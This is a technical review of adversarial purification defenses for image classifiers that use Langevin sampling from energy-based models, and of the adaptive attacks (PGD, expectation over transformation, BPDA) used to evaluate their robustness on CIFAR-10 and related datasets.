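# Adaptive attacks on adversarial defenses that purify images with Langevin sampling

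## How a Langevin chain is used to defend a classifier

Adversarial purification is meant to protect an image classifier from tampered inputs without retraining the classifier to withstand them. A second program alters every incoming image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove whatever an attacker added. One version does this with a long random walk. A neural network gives each image a score called an energy, and the purifier takes many small, noisy steps toward images of lower energy. How well this defense works has been hard to establish, because the randomness and length of the walk make it difficult to test.

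### Adversarial examples and measured robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires that the changed image be close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier's label for it differ from the true one.

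Most experiments on these purifiers use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers in all. The usual budget for keeping an attacked picture close to the original is an $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") bound of 8/255. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 levels on the 255-level brightness scale, about 3% of the range.

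The attacker in these tests has white-box access, meaning the classifier's weights and full details of the defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on hiding the design. They let the defender keep secret only the random numbers newly generated for each input, since the defender can replace these at will and the attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. The attacker of a random purifier therefore knows the distribution of its noise but not the particular noise it will use next.

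Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the standard attack. It starts at a random point in the set $S$ of allowed images and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_i, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size, often 2/255. The projection $\Pi_S$ clips each value so that it stays within 8/255 of the original and inside the legal range from 0 to 1. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the budget limits each value separately: over a small step, the loss rises fastest when every value moves by the full step in whichever direction helps. (Despite the name, the attacker is climbing.)

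Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the purifier and classifier together label correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test images that they label correctly.

A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. When PGD fails on an image, a perturbation that works may still exist somewhere in the 3,072-dimensional box of allowed changes, and nobody can search the whole box. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, an audit of nine defenses, one of them a purifier with a much shorter chain. The gap between measured and true robust accuracy can be wide. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran an automatic set of attacks on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust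 accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This suggests that gradient methods are not missing a far better perturbation nearby. The evidence comes from deterministic networks whose gradients the attacker can compute exactly, whereas a Langevin purifier is stochastic and its gradients are much harder to obtain.

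### Energy-based models and Langevin steps

An energy-based model (EBM) is a network $U$ that takes in an image $x$ and returns a single number, the energy. It defines a probability density over images,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\{-U(x)\},$$

so low energy means high probability. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability equal one, and since it is an integral over every possible image, nobody can compute it. Fortunately the gradient of $\log p(x)$ is just $-\nabla U(x)$, with no $Z$ in it. Anyone holding the network can work out which way to nudge an image to make it more probable, without knowing how probable it is.

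A Langevin chain does this nudging over and over, with noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k) + \tau z_k.$$

Each $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise with unit variance in every pixel value, and $\tau$ sets the step size. The gradient term moves the image toward lower energy, while the noise keeps it from settling at a minimum. If the steps are small and the chain runs long enough, the images it produces approximately follow $p$, wherever the chain began.

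With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\tau = 0.01$, the value in the defense described below, each Langevin step adds noise with a standard deviation of about a third of the attacker's 8/255 limit. Independent noise accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, so after ten steps the noise alone matches that limit. After 1,500 steps it would reach about 0.39 if nothing opposed it, which is enough to obscure any photograph. The energy gradient opposes the noise, so the defense depends heavily on how well the EBM has learned what photographs look like.

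Each training update lowers the energy of a batch of real images and raises the energy of a batch generated by the chain. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found that in earlier models trained this way, short chains produced realistic images but longer chains drifted into unrealistic, oversaturated ones. A purifier that needs a long chain cannot use such a model, because the classifier would receive these unrealistic images.

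### The 2021 defense

The main target of the attacks in the following sections is the purifier from *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), presented at ICLR 2021. The defense combines two networks trained independently on the same dataset. The classifier $f$ is a WideResNet-28-10, a common and fairly large image network, and was trained without adversarial examples. The EBM is much smaller, with fewer than 700,000 parameters, and was trained without labels.

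Hill and colleagues trained their EBM in two stages to keep it stable over long Langevin chains. The first 50,000 updates used Adam, which quickly gets short chains to produce realistic images. Another 100,000 updates used plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, which gradually made images from long chains resemble those from short chains. When they used Adam throughout, long chains oversaturated the images and the defense could not reach high accuracy even without an attacker.

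The purifier $T(x)$ consists of $K = 1500$ Langevin steps with $\tau = 0.01$, starting from the incoming image. One run of $T$ on one input, followed by one classification, is a *draw*. The classifier's output is a list of logits, one score per class, and because the noise is new each time, two draws on the same photograph can disagree about the label. Hill and colleagues therefore took the object they were defending to be the average over all possible draws:

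$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big].$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest average logit. This expected classifier $F$ is deterministic even though $T$ is not. No one can evaluate it exactly, so in practice the defender runs $H$ draws in parallel and averages them:

$$\hat F_H(x) = \frac{f(x^{(1)}) + f(x^{(2)}) + \cdots + f(x^{(H)})}{H},$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(H)}$ are the purified images that come out of $H$ separate runs of $T$ on $x$.

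Hill and colleagues used $H = 150$ draws for final verdicts. The number of draws affects accuracy even without an attack. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, retrained a version of this defense and measured a natural accuracy of 75.88% with one draw per image and 84.51% with 50. Too few draws also undermine the upper-bound argument above, because chance alone can then produce a wrong label. A tester who counts that label as a successful attack will report too low a robust accuracy.

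With 150 draws, the 2021 defense has a natural accuracy of 84.12%. The same classifier without the purifier gets 95.30%, so purification lowers accuracy on unattacked images by about 11 points.

The distribution a Langevin chain converges to does not depend on the starting image, so a chain run long enough loses the attacker's perturbation. It also loses the class of the original image, which would make it useless as a defense. The defense therefore relies on metastability, the chain's tendency to stay in one valley of the energy landscape for a long time before crossing into another. *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces* (Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu, 2018) describes how even a shallow valley can trap a diffusing chain if the noise is low enough. If the valleys roughly match the classes, there is a period when the chain has scrambled the attacker's fine adjustments but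 the image still shows the same kind of object. Hill and colleagues report that this match arises by itself between a well-behaved energy-based model (EBM) and an ordinary classifier.

The guarantee that the chain forgets its starting image holds only for an infinitely long chain. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their samples keep some dependence on the starting image at every length that was practical to run. Classification would fail without this dependence, but it also gives an attacker a possible way to influence the output. The theory doesn't establish whether the dependence preserves only the object's class or also something exploitable, so this has to be tested with an attack.

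Hill and colleagues tried chains of different lengths on 1,000 test images. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection. Protection then grew with length and leveled off at around 2,000 steps. They chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computing time. Purifying a batch of 100 images took about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so at that rate 150 draws on a single photograph take around 20 seconds. An attacker who probes the defense hundreds of times per image faces similar computing demands.

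### A test that ignores the purifier

Hill and colleagues began with an easy test of the defense, running PGD against the classifier $f$ alone with the 8/255 budget and then giving the resulting images to the full defense. The attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 95.30% to 0%, but accuracy with the defense was 78.91%.

Accuracy in this test depended heavily on both the chain length and the EBM. With only 10 Langevin steps in front of the classifier, accuracy on the attacked images was 0.01%. Hill and colleagues also ran the test with 1,500 steps on two earlier EBMs, one published by Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch in 2019 and the other by Will Grathwohl and colleagues in 2020. Accuracy was 37.5% and 23.8%, respectively. The long chain under the better-trained EBM therefore removes most perturbations of this type.

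This type of attack is weak, though. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, call such attacks "preprocessor-blind" and rank them the weakest on their list. They treat them as transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and hopes that it also works on another. Here the attacker computes the perturbation on $f$ alone but has to fool $f$ with $T$ in front of it. PGD finds an image on which $f$ has a high loss, but $f$ receives only what remains of that image after 1,500 noisy steps.

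Transfer attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is, as Mądry and colleagues found with a classifier that had no purifier. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and attacked it within the 8/255 budget. When they computed the perturbations on a separate copy of the network that had only ordinary training, the robust network's accuracy was 86.0%. Accuracy fell to 45.8% when they computed the perturbations on the robust network itself, using a somewhat longer PGD run.

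The blind test is worth running because failing it would show that a defense doesn't work, but passing it shows little. Carlini and colleagues write that evaluation against attacks that do not adapt to the defense is "of very limited utility", and the 78.91% is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Accuracy was much lower under attacks that did adapt. It was 54.90% under the attack Hill and colleagues ran, and 6.08% under the one Du and colleagues ran in 2026 on a retrained, smoother version of the design.

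### What an adaptive attacker needs

An attacker who takes the purifier into account wants the gradient of the loss $L(F(x), y)$, where $F$ includes the whole chain. This gradient would give the direction to move the input so that the image is still misclassified after purification.

Randomness is one obstacle to an attacker, because each purification run draws a new sequence of 1,500 noise vectors. A perturbation computed from the gradient of a single run may work against that run's sequence but fail against the next.

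The other obstacle is that the gradient of the chain is hard to compute and may be hard to use. Each Langevin step contains a gradient of the EBM, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives of $U$, and the attacker has to do this for all 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a typical graphics card has. The chain rule also multiplies 1,500 matrices, and their product can shrink toward zero or grow very large.

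Athalye and colleagues described both problems in 2018, calling them stochastic gradients and vanishing or exploding gradients. They examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR and found that seven appeared strong because attackers could not readily use their gradients. Attacks adapted to this problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Randomness and hard-to-use gradients make a harmful perturbation harder to find, but the perturbation may still exist.

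## Averaging the attack gradient over random chains

Randomness is the easier of the two obstacles. The attacker knows the distribution of the noise, so they can run the purifier many times and follow the average gradient. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Why one draw misleads PGD

Each chain uses a sequence of noise vectors, $z$. When $z$ is fixed, the purifier is a deterministic function and the loss has an ordinary gradient. With a different $z$, the chain follows a different path to a different image, and the best direction in which to change a given pixel may reverse.

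PGD makes this worse because it keeps only the sign of the gradient. Brightening a certain pixel value may barely change the loss on average but raise or lower it a lot in any single draw. PGD still moves that value by the full 2/255, in a nearly random direction. Even a value with a sizable average gradient can move the wrong way if the noise is larger than that average.

With EOT, each PGD step goes as follows:

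1. Make $H$ copies of the current image $x$.
2. Run a separate Langevin chain on each copy, with its own noise.
3. Classify the $H$ purified images and average their logits to get $\hat F_H(x)$.
4. Compute one loss, $L(\hat F_H(x), y)$.
5. Differentiate that loss with respect to $x$, take the sign, move and project. The next step starts again with new noise.

The gradient in the last step is an average over the chains:

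$$\nabla_x L(\hat F_H(x), y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} J_h^\top g, \qquad g = \nabla_F L(\hat F_H(x), y).$$

Here $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits from draw $h$ with respect to the input image, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the averaged logits, which is the same for every draw. Computing $J_h^\top g$ exactly requires backpropagating through all 1,500 steps. Hill and colleagues avoided this by treating the chain as the identity.

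### The loss of the mean and the mean of the losses

EOT began as a way to attack classifiers in the physical world. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make objects that a classifier would mislabel from any viewpoint, so their random transformation rendered the object at a random angle, distance and lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and the classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. Rendering new poses took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 at the next step. Reusing noise would save almost no computation in an attack on a Langevin defense, because noise is easy to generate and the attacker must still rerun the chain whenever the image changes.

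Their objective averages the losses of the separate draws, whereas Hill and colleagues average the logits and then take one loss. The two can favor different perturbations. In a problem with two classes and two draws, let the margin $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the wrong one's, so that the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. One perturbation gives margins of −1 and −1, and the defense misclassifies the image. Another gives −6 and +8, which average to +1, and the defense classifies the image correctly. The mean of the losses is 1.31 for the first and 3.00 for the second, so maximizing it picks the second perturbation, which fails. The loss of the mean logits is 1.31 for the first and 0.31 for the second, so maximizing it picks the first, which succeeds.

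*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) compared averaging losses with averaging logits in attacks on a defense that applies a random series of blurs, distortions, color changes and other transformations to each image. The tests mainly used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. In a 200-step attack that averaged losses across draws, going from 5 to 20 draws per step did not help the attack, as robust accuracy was 74.81% with 5 draws and 76.06% with 20. When the attack averaged logits and used a linear loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one), the same increase in draws lowered robust accuracy from 70.67% to 62.48%. Cross-entropy on the mean logits was also among the strongest attacks tested.

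The linear loss has a small theoretical advantage. Cross-entropy is nonlinear in the logits, so its gradient at a noisy average of logits is slightly biased when $H$ is small. A linear loss avoids this bias as long as the same wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes.

### How many draws a step needs

Consider a single pixel value. Let its gradient in one draw be normally distributed with a positive mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ four times as large. The average of $H$ independent draws has the same mean but a standard deviation of only $\sigma/\sqrt{H}$, so the chance that it has the correct sign is

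$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{H}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{H}}{4}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average progress per PGD step is the chance of moving the right way minus the chance of moving the wrong way.

| Draws $H$ | Chance of correct sign | Average progress, as a share of a full step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
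| 5 | 71% | 42% |
| 15 | 83% | 67% |
| 20 | 87% | 74% |
| 30 | 91% | 83% |
| 150 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Averaging the gradient over 15 random chains more than triples the attack's progress compared with using one. Going from 15 to 30 chains adds only about a quarter more progress and doubles the computation. For a given noise level, the pixel values most likely to move the wrong way are those with the smallest mean gradients, where a wrong move sets the attack back least.

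When Hill and colleagues varied the number of attack draws against their defense on 1,000 test images, the attack's strength also leveled off, at 20 to 30 draws. Their main evaluation used 15 draws, so the attack was slightly weaker than it could have been, but they also ran it from five random starting points and thought this likely made up some of the difference.

Hill and colleagues used only 15 draws per PGD step because each draw takes 1,500 Langevin steps. A full run of 50 PGD steps on one image therefore takes more than 1.1 million Langevin steps, and one pass over the CIFAR-10 test set took about two and a half days on four consumer graphics cards. Using 150 draws at every PGD step would have taken roughly ten times as long, so they used 150 only to confirm apparent successes.

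Du and colleagues used 20 draws and 100 PGD steps in their CIFAR-10 attacks. They describe the 2021 attack as also using 20 draws, but Hill and colleagues' published algorithm lists 15. Going by the 2021 measurements, increasing the draws from 15 to 20 has much too small an effect to explain a fall from 54.90% to 6.08%. But those measurements come from an attack that used the identity approximation. Exact gradients may be more or less noisy, so an attack that uses them may level off at a different number of draws.

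### When averaging is worth the cost

An attacker with a fixed amount of computing can use it for more draws per step or for more steps. To compare the two, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, took five defenses that earlier attackers had broken with between 10 and 1,000 draws per step and attacked them with one draw per step. All five failed again, with attack success rates between 96.1% and 100%. One of these defenses randomly resizes and pads the image. The original attack on it took 1,000 steps of 30 draws each, but Gao and colleagues broke it just as completely with 200 steps of one draw each.

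In the one-pixel example, suppose the value starts at its original level and PGD takes steps of 2/255, using one draw per step. The value drifts in the right direction, but random moves set it back, and in the long run it averages 4.4/255 out of a possible 8/255. With steps of 0.5/255, the setbacks are smaller and the long-run average rises to 7.0/255. Using fifteen draws per step at the original step size gives 7.5/255. With small steps, much of the averaging therefore happens over time. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports the same pattern in real attacks, where PGD without EOT did better with small steps and PGD with EOT did better with larger ones.

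Explicit averaging helps when there is enough noise. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defense that adds Gaussian noise to the image and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attack that took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step moved 40.3% of images into a chosen wrong class. With the same total number of gradients, an attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8%.

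The Langevin purifier is probably one of the noisier defenses, since the attack on it kept improving up to at least 20 draws per step. The attacks in that test didn't all use the same amount of compute, so extra steps might have worked as well as extra draws. But Hill and colleagues also ran a much longer attack with 20 draws per step, and most of its successes came in the first 50 steps.

These attacks may still be too small. The appendix criticizes the published evaluation of DiffPure, a purifier built on a diffusion model, for using only 100 steps and 20 to 30 draws, when simpler defenses had needed far more. The 2021 and 2026 attacks on the Langevin purifier are no bigger than the DiffPure evaluation.

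Gao and colleagues also doubt that randomness gives a classifier lasting protection. They argue that noise hinders the attacker largely by making the classifier worse, and that training the classifier to cope with the noise undoes much of the benefit. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25, their targeted attack succeeded 1.1% of the time against a classifier not trained on noisy images, but that classifier's natural accuracy was 14.7%. After training on noisy images, its natural accuracy was 77.9% and the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time. They prove the trade-off only for a simple one-dimensional problem, though they expect it to hold for purifiers that add noise and then remove it. A Langevin chain also moves the image toward lower energy, which might remove a perturbation instead of just masking it with noise, so their argument doesn't settle whether the trade-off applies to Langevin purification.

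### Getting a less noisy gradient from the same draws

Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks were strongest when their gradient samples varied least. To reduce this variation, they averaged the logits and gave less weight to gradients that pass through the classifier's main layers than to those that pass through its shortcut connections. They also added momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients, so that draws from earlier steps keep contributing to later ones.

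On Imagenette, these changes together cut robust accuracy from 70.79% under ordinary EOT to 6.34%. Momentum alone cut it to 23%, and the other changes without momentum cut it to 51%. The drop on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 33.83% to 29.91%. Momentum looks useful against a Langevin purifier because it reuses old gradients without further sampling, while each new draw takes 1,500 steps. Hill and colleagues used PGD without momentum.

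They also used the same order of transformations for all the draws within a step, but let the other random choices vary. The average was biased, because it covered only one of the possible orders, but it was less noisy. This change alone lowered accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.

### Fixing the random seed

An evaluator can fix all the noise by setting the seed of the random number generator. Every chain then uses the same known $z$, so the attack maximizes $L(f(T(x; z)), y)$ with a single draw and no sampling error.

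If the attack still fails with the noise fixed, the difficulty lies in the gradient or the search. If it succeeds where EOT fails, the randomness was providing the protection. Croce and colleagues compared EOT with a fixed seed on a defense by Mao and colleagues that adjusts each image through 40 optimization steps. Robust accuracy was 58.4% with 16 EOT draws and 56.4% with a fixed seed, so randomness accounted for only about two points. The classifier alone scored 59.4%, so the defense made it slightly less robust.

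A fixed seed also changes the threat model, because the attacker knows the random numbers that the defender may normally keep secret. The evaluator has to test the perturbation again with fresh noise, because a perturbation that succeeds against one known noise sequence may still fail against the expected classifier $F$.

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, argue that purifiers should also withstand this stronger attacker, though they concede that the setting may be less practical. They cite tests by Liu and colleagues in which random purifiers could lose most of their robust accuracy against such an attacker. Their own purifier reuses the same noise samples every time, so it is natural to assume that the attacker knows the noise. They also describe the accuracy measured under such an attack as a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy. This would hold for the best possible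 attack, but a real PGD run can miss a successful perturbation even when the attacker knows the noise.

### Noise and bias

Averaging reduces the noise in a gradient estimate but leaves any bias in place, so if the bias reverses the sign of the mean, averaging more draws makes the estimated sign wrong more often. In the one-pixel example, the true mean gradient is $+0.25\sigma$. If the attacker's approximation has a mean of $-0.1\sigma$ instead, the estimated sign is correct 46% of the time with one draw, 33% with 20 draws and 11% with 150.

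A little bias can be worth accepting if it removes a lot of noise, as with the fixed order of transformations. Against the Langevin purifier, however, the identity approximation made the attack much weaker. When Du and colleagues attacked their smooth EBM with 20 draws per step, robust accuracy was 49.80% with the identity approximation and 6.08% with exact gradients.

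## Treating the chain as the identity in the backward pass

The identity approximation is the simplest form of backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018 for defenses that an attacker can run but can't usefully differentiate. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass and replaces it with a simple differentiable function only when computing the gradient.

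For a single draw of the Langevin purifier, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(f(T(x)), y) = D^\top\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y), \qquad z = T(x).$$

The second factor is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which ordinary backpropagation computes quickly. $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purified image with respect to the incoming one, and it is slow to compute because the derivatives run through all 1,500 steps. A purifier should return almost the same picture it received, so the attacker pretends that $T(x) = x$ and sets $D$ to the identity matrix. The attacker works out how the purified image would have to change to raise the loss, then makes that change to the original image.

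The forward pass has to use the real purifier. An attacker who sets $T(x) = x$ in both passes is attacking the undefended classifier, which is the blind test that left the 2021 defense at 78.91%. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defense in both passes was completely ineffective against one purifier and many times less effective against a defense that re-encodes pixel values.

### When the identity is a reasonable stand-in

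Suppose a defense rounds every brightness level to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Over larger changes, the output rises by about as much as the input, so the derivative of the identity is more useful than the exact one. Athalye and colleagues used the identity against a defense of this kind and against JPEG compression. They also note that BPDA can provide a more useful gradient for a defense that is already differentiable, as a Langevin chain is.

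Hill and colleagues considered the identity reasonable for any purifier that removes the perturbation but keeps the main features of the image. That condition concerns how closely the purified image resembles the input, but the attack depends on how the purified image changes when the input does. An ideal purifier returns the original photograph whatever the attacker has added. Its output is always within 8/255 of its input, yet the attacker's changes have no effect on it. An identity attack fails against this purifier, as it should. The attack would also fail against a flawed purifier that erased changes computed from the identity gradient but let other harmful changes through. A tester who sees only the robust accuracy can't tell the two purifiers apart.

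Athalye and colleagues warn that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate even when the approximation is sound. Their own attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps.

### Early attacks on purifiers

PixelDefend, a purifier from 2018, uses a generative model to search for the most probable image within a small distance of the incoming one. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier and a budget of about 8/255. They dismissed attacking the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation. BPDA avoids both problems, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 9%, although they used a newer version of the generative model, so the defense was not quite identical. Putting PixelDefend in front of a classifier already trained on adversarial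 examples added no robustness.

Athalye and colleagues also combined BPDA with EOT against two defenses that are random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills them in, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used the same combination on ME-Net, which hides part of the image and reconstructs it. Hill and colleagues list ME-Net's accuracy under this attack as 15% on CIFAR-10.

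Defense-GAN was one of the first purifiers to rely on an optimization loop, and one of the hardest to attack with BPDA. It uses gradient descent to find the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues constructed adversarial images of handwritten digits that a perfect search would have left unchanged, but the real search altered them and the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

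### The combined attack on the 2021 defense

Hill and colleagues described BPDA with EOT as the strongest known attack on defenses that process the image before classification, and made it their main test. With the identity in place of each chain, the attack gradient becomes

$$\Delta(x, y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_{x^{(h)}} L\big(\hat F_H(x), y\big),$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(H)}$ are again the purified images. For each test photograph, the procedure is as follows:

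1. Purify the unmodified photograph 150 times and average the logits. If the label is already wrong, count the image as a failure and go on to the next.
2. Start the attack at a random point within 8/255 of the photograph, clipped to the legal range.
3. Run 15 Langevin chains from the current image, average the logits and note the predicted label.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to each of the 15 purified images, and average the 15 gradients.
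5. If the label in step 3 was wrong, run 150 fresh draws. If they also give a wrong label, record a successful attack and stop.
6. Otherwise, move every pixel value by 2/255 according to the sign of the averaged gradient, project the result back into the allowed set, and return to step 3.

The attack makes up to 50 moves and then checks the image that the last one produced. Step 5 guards against mislabeling by chance.

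Running the purifier forward takes nearly all of the attack's time, and the gradient adds little. Mitchell (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models*, estimates that one PGD step against the classifier takes about as long as 30 Langevin steps, or 2% of a full chain. Hill and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from five random starts each. They report two and a half days, but at 13 seconds per hundred chains, that is roughly the time needed for a single start, so all five may have taken up to 12 days.

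### Results on three datasets

The main alternative to purification was adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on attacked images. Hill and colleagues compared their defense with the standard version by Mądry and colleagues and with two refinements from 2019, TRADES and a semi-supervised method that also learns from unlabeled images. They also compared it with standard adversarial training on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

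| Dataset | Defense | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Langevin purifier | 84.12% | 54.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.9% | 56.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | Semi-supervised adversarial training | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| SVHN | Langevin purifier | 92.23% | 67.55% |
| SVHN | Standard adversarial training | 89.57% | 50.39% |
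| CIFAR-100 | Langevin purifier | 51.66% | 26.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 59.58% | 25.47% |

The purifier beat standard adversarial training on all three datasets, although on CIFAR-100 its lead was less than a point and its natural accuracy was eight points lower. No earlier purifier had performed nearly as well with an ordinary classifier. MALADE, which also used Langevin steps, had kept less than 1% of its accuracy under PGD. Hill and colleagues concluded that they had solved the long-standing problem of securing a classifier after normal training.

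The comparison favors the purifier, however, because the attack on it used less accurate gradients. An attacker can compute exact gradients for an adversarially trained network. In 2022, Croce and colleagues used stronger attacks on the semi-supervised classifier and measured 59.2% on 1,000 images, only about three points below the figure in the table. The purifier's 54.90% depends on an approximate gradient, so it could be much further above the true value.

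Hill and colleagues also tried an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the combined size of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) rather than the size of each change. The purifier was much more robust than standard adversarial training at medium and large $\ell_2$ budgets. It was also more robust than the semi-supervised method, which had beaten it under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because the adversarially trained networks were trained against one type of attack, whereas the purifier's training involved no attacks. That is plausible, but the $\ell_2$ attack on the purifier also relied on the identity approximation.

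### Chain length affects the attack as well as the defense

The same attack, reduced to seven draws per attack step, produced the earlier finding that protection grows with chain length and levels off near 2,000 Langevin steps. A longer chain has more time to erase a perturbation, but it also moves the image further from its starting point, which makes the identity a worse approximation. Either effect would raise the measured robust accuracy, so the curve alone can't show how much of the rise is real protection.

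The blind test helps here because its gradient doesn't involve the purifier. It showed that long chains erase most perturbations aimed at the classifier alone. They may not erase perturbations aimed at the classifier and chain together, but an attacker with a poor approximation of the chain would have trouble finding such perturbations.

When Hill and colleagues ran the attack for 1,000 steps, few images broke after the first 50, and some of those probably broke by chance. They concluded that their reported figure was an accurate estimate of the defense's accuracy against this particular attack. The evidence supports that conclusion, but more steps and draws don't correct a biased gradient, so the test left open whether a more accurate gradient would break more images.

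### A standard yardstick

Other work soon adopted the attack, often with the same settings. *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used it to test EBMs with a less demanding training goal. The 2021 models had to keep images realistic for 100,000 Langevin steps or more, although the defense needed only 1,500. The new "mid-run" models had to do so for only about 2,000 steps. At each training update, the program took a batch from a stored bank of images and ran about 100 Langevin steps on it. Each image in the batch then had a 5% chance of being replaced by a new one from a pretrained image generator, so an image went through 2,000 steps on average before it was replaced.

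On CIFAR-10, a mid-run purifier with 1,500 steps had 56.7% robust accuracy on 5,000 test images. This was slightly better than the 2021 result, but natural accuracy was about five points lower, at 79%. The easier training also made it possible to defend ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. With 200 Langevin steps and an attack budget of 2/255, natural accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8% on 10,000 images.

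A heavier attack on the ImageNet defense, with 32 draws per step and 200 steps instead of 50, left robust accuracy at 38% on 1,600 images. Hill and colleagues describe this as consistent with their main result, but the drop is about three standard errors given the sample sizes, so the extra computation probably found more successful perturbations.

Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, used attacks on the purifier to measure how well an EBM had learned. They wanted to know whether faster sampling, which future quantum computers might provide, would produce better models. They trained five EBMs on CIFAR-10 with between 50 and 200 Langevin steps per update, then used each one to purify images with 1,500 steps. Under BPDA with EOT, the EBMs trained with more steps kept more of their accuracy. Their accuracy before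 the attack was also higher, so part of the gain may come from better image quality rather than greater resistance to attack.

Because the attack requires so much computation, Crum and colleagues ran it only at 8/255 and used the blind attack to compare other perturbation budgets. From the blind results, they projected that about 553 Langevin steps per training update would fully restore the classifier's accuracy at 8/255. This projection extrapolates linearly from models trained with at most 200 steps and assumes an attacker who ignores the purifier.

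Purifiers built on diffusion models scored much higher on the same test. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) purify an image over a few optimization steps, using a diffusion model to make it more realistic. With the 2021 attack settings, they reported a robust accuracy of 90.59% and a natural accuracy of 93.44% on CIFAR-10. The Langevin purifier came last among the five purifiers they listed with the same classifier architecture.

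A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives reason to distrust these scores. They replaced the identity with a single denoising step by the diffusion model, which approximates their purifier more closely, and differentiated through that step. Robust accuracy fell by about 23 points, to 67.68%, even though natural accuracy was slightly higher in this experiment. Two other purifiers they listed under both types of attack scored at least 30 points lower when the attack did not use the identity.

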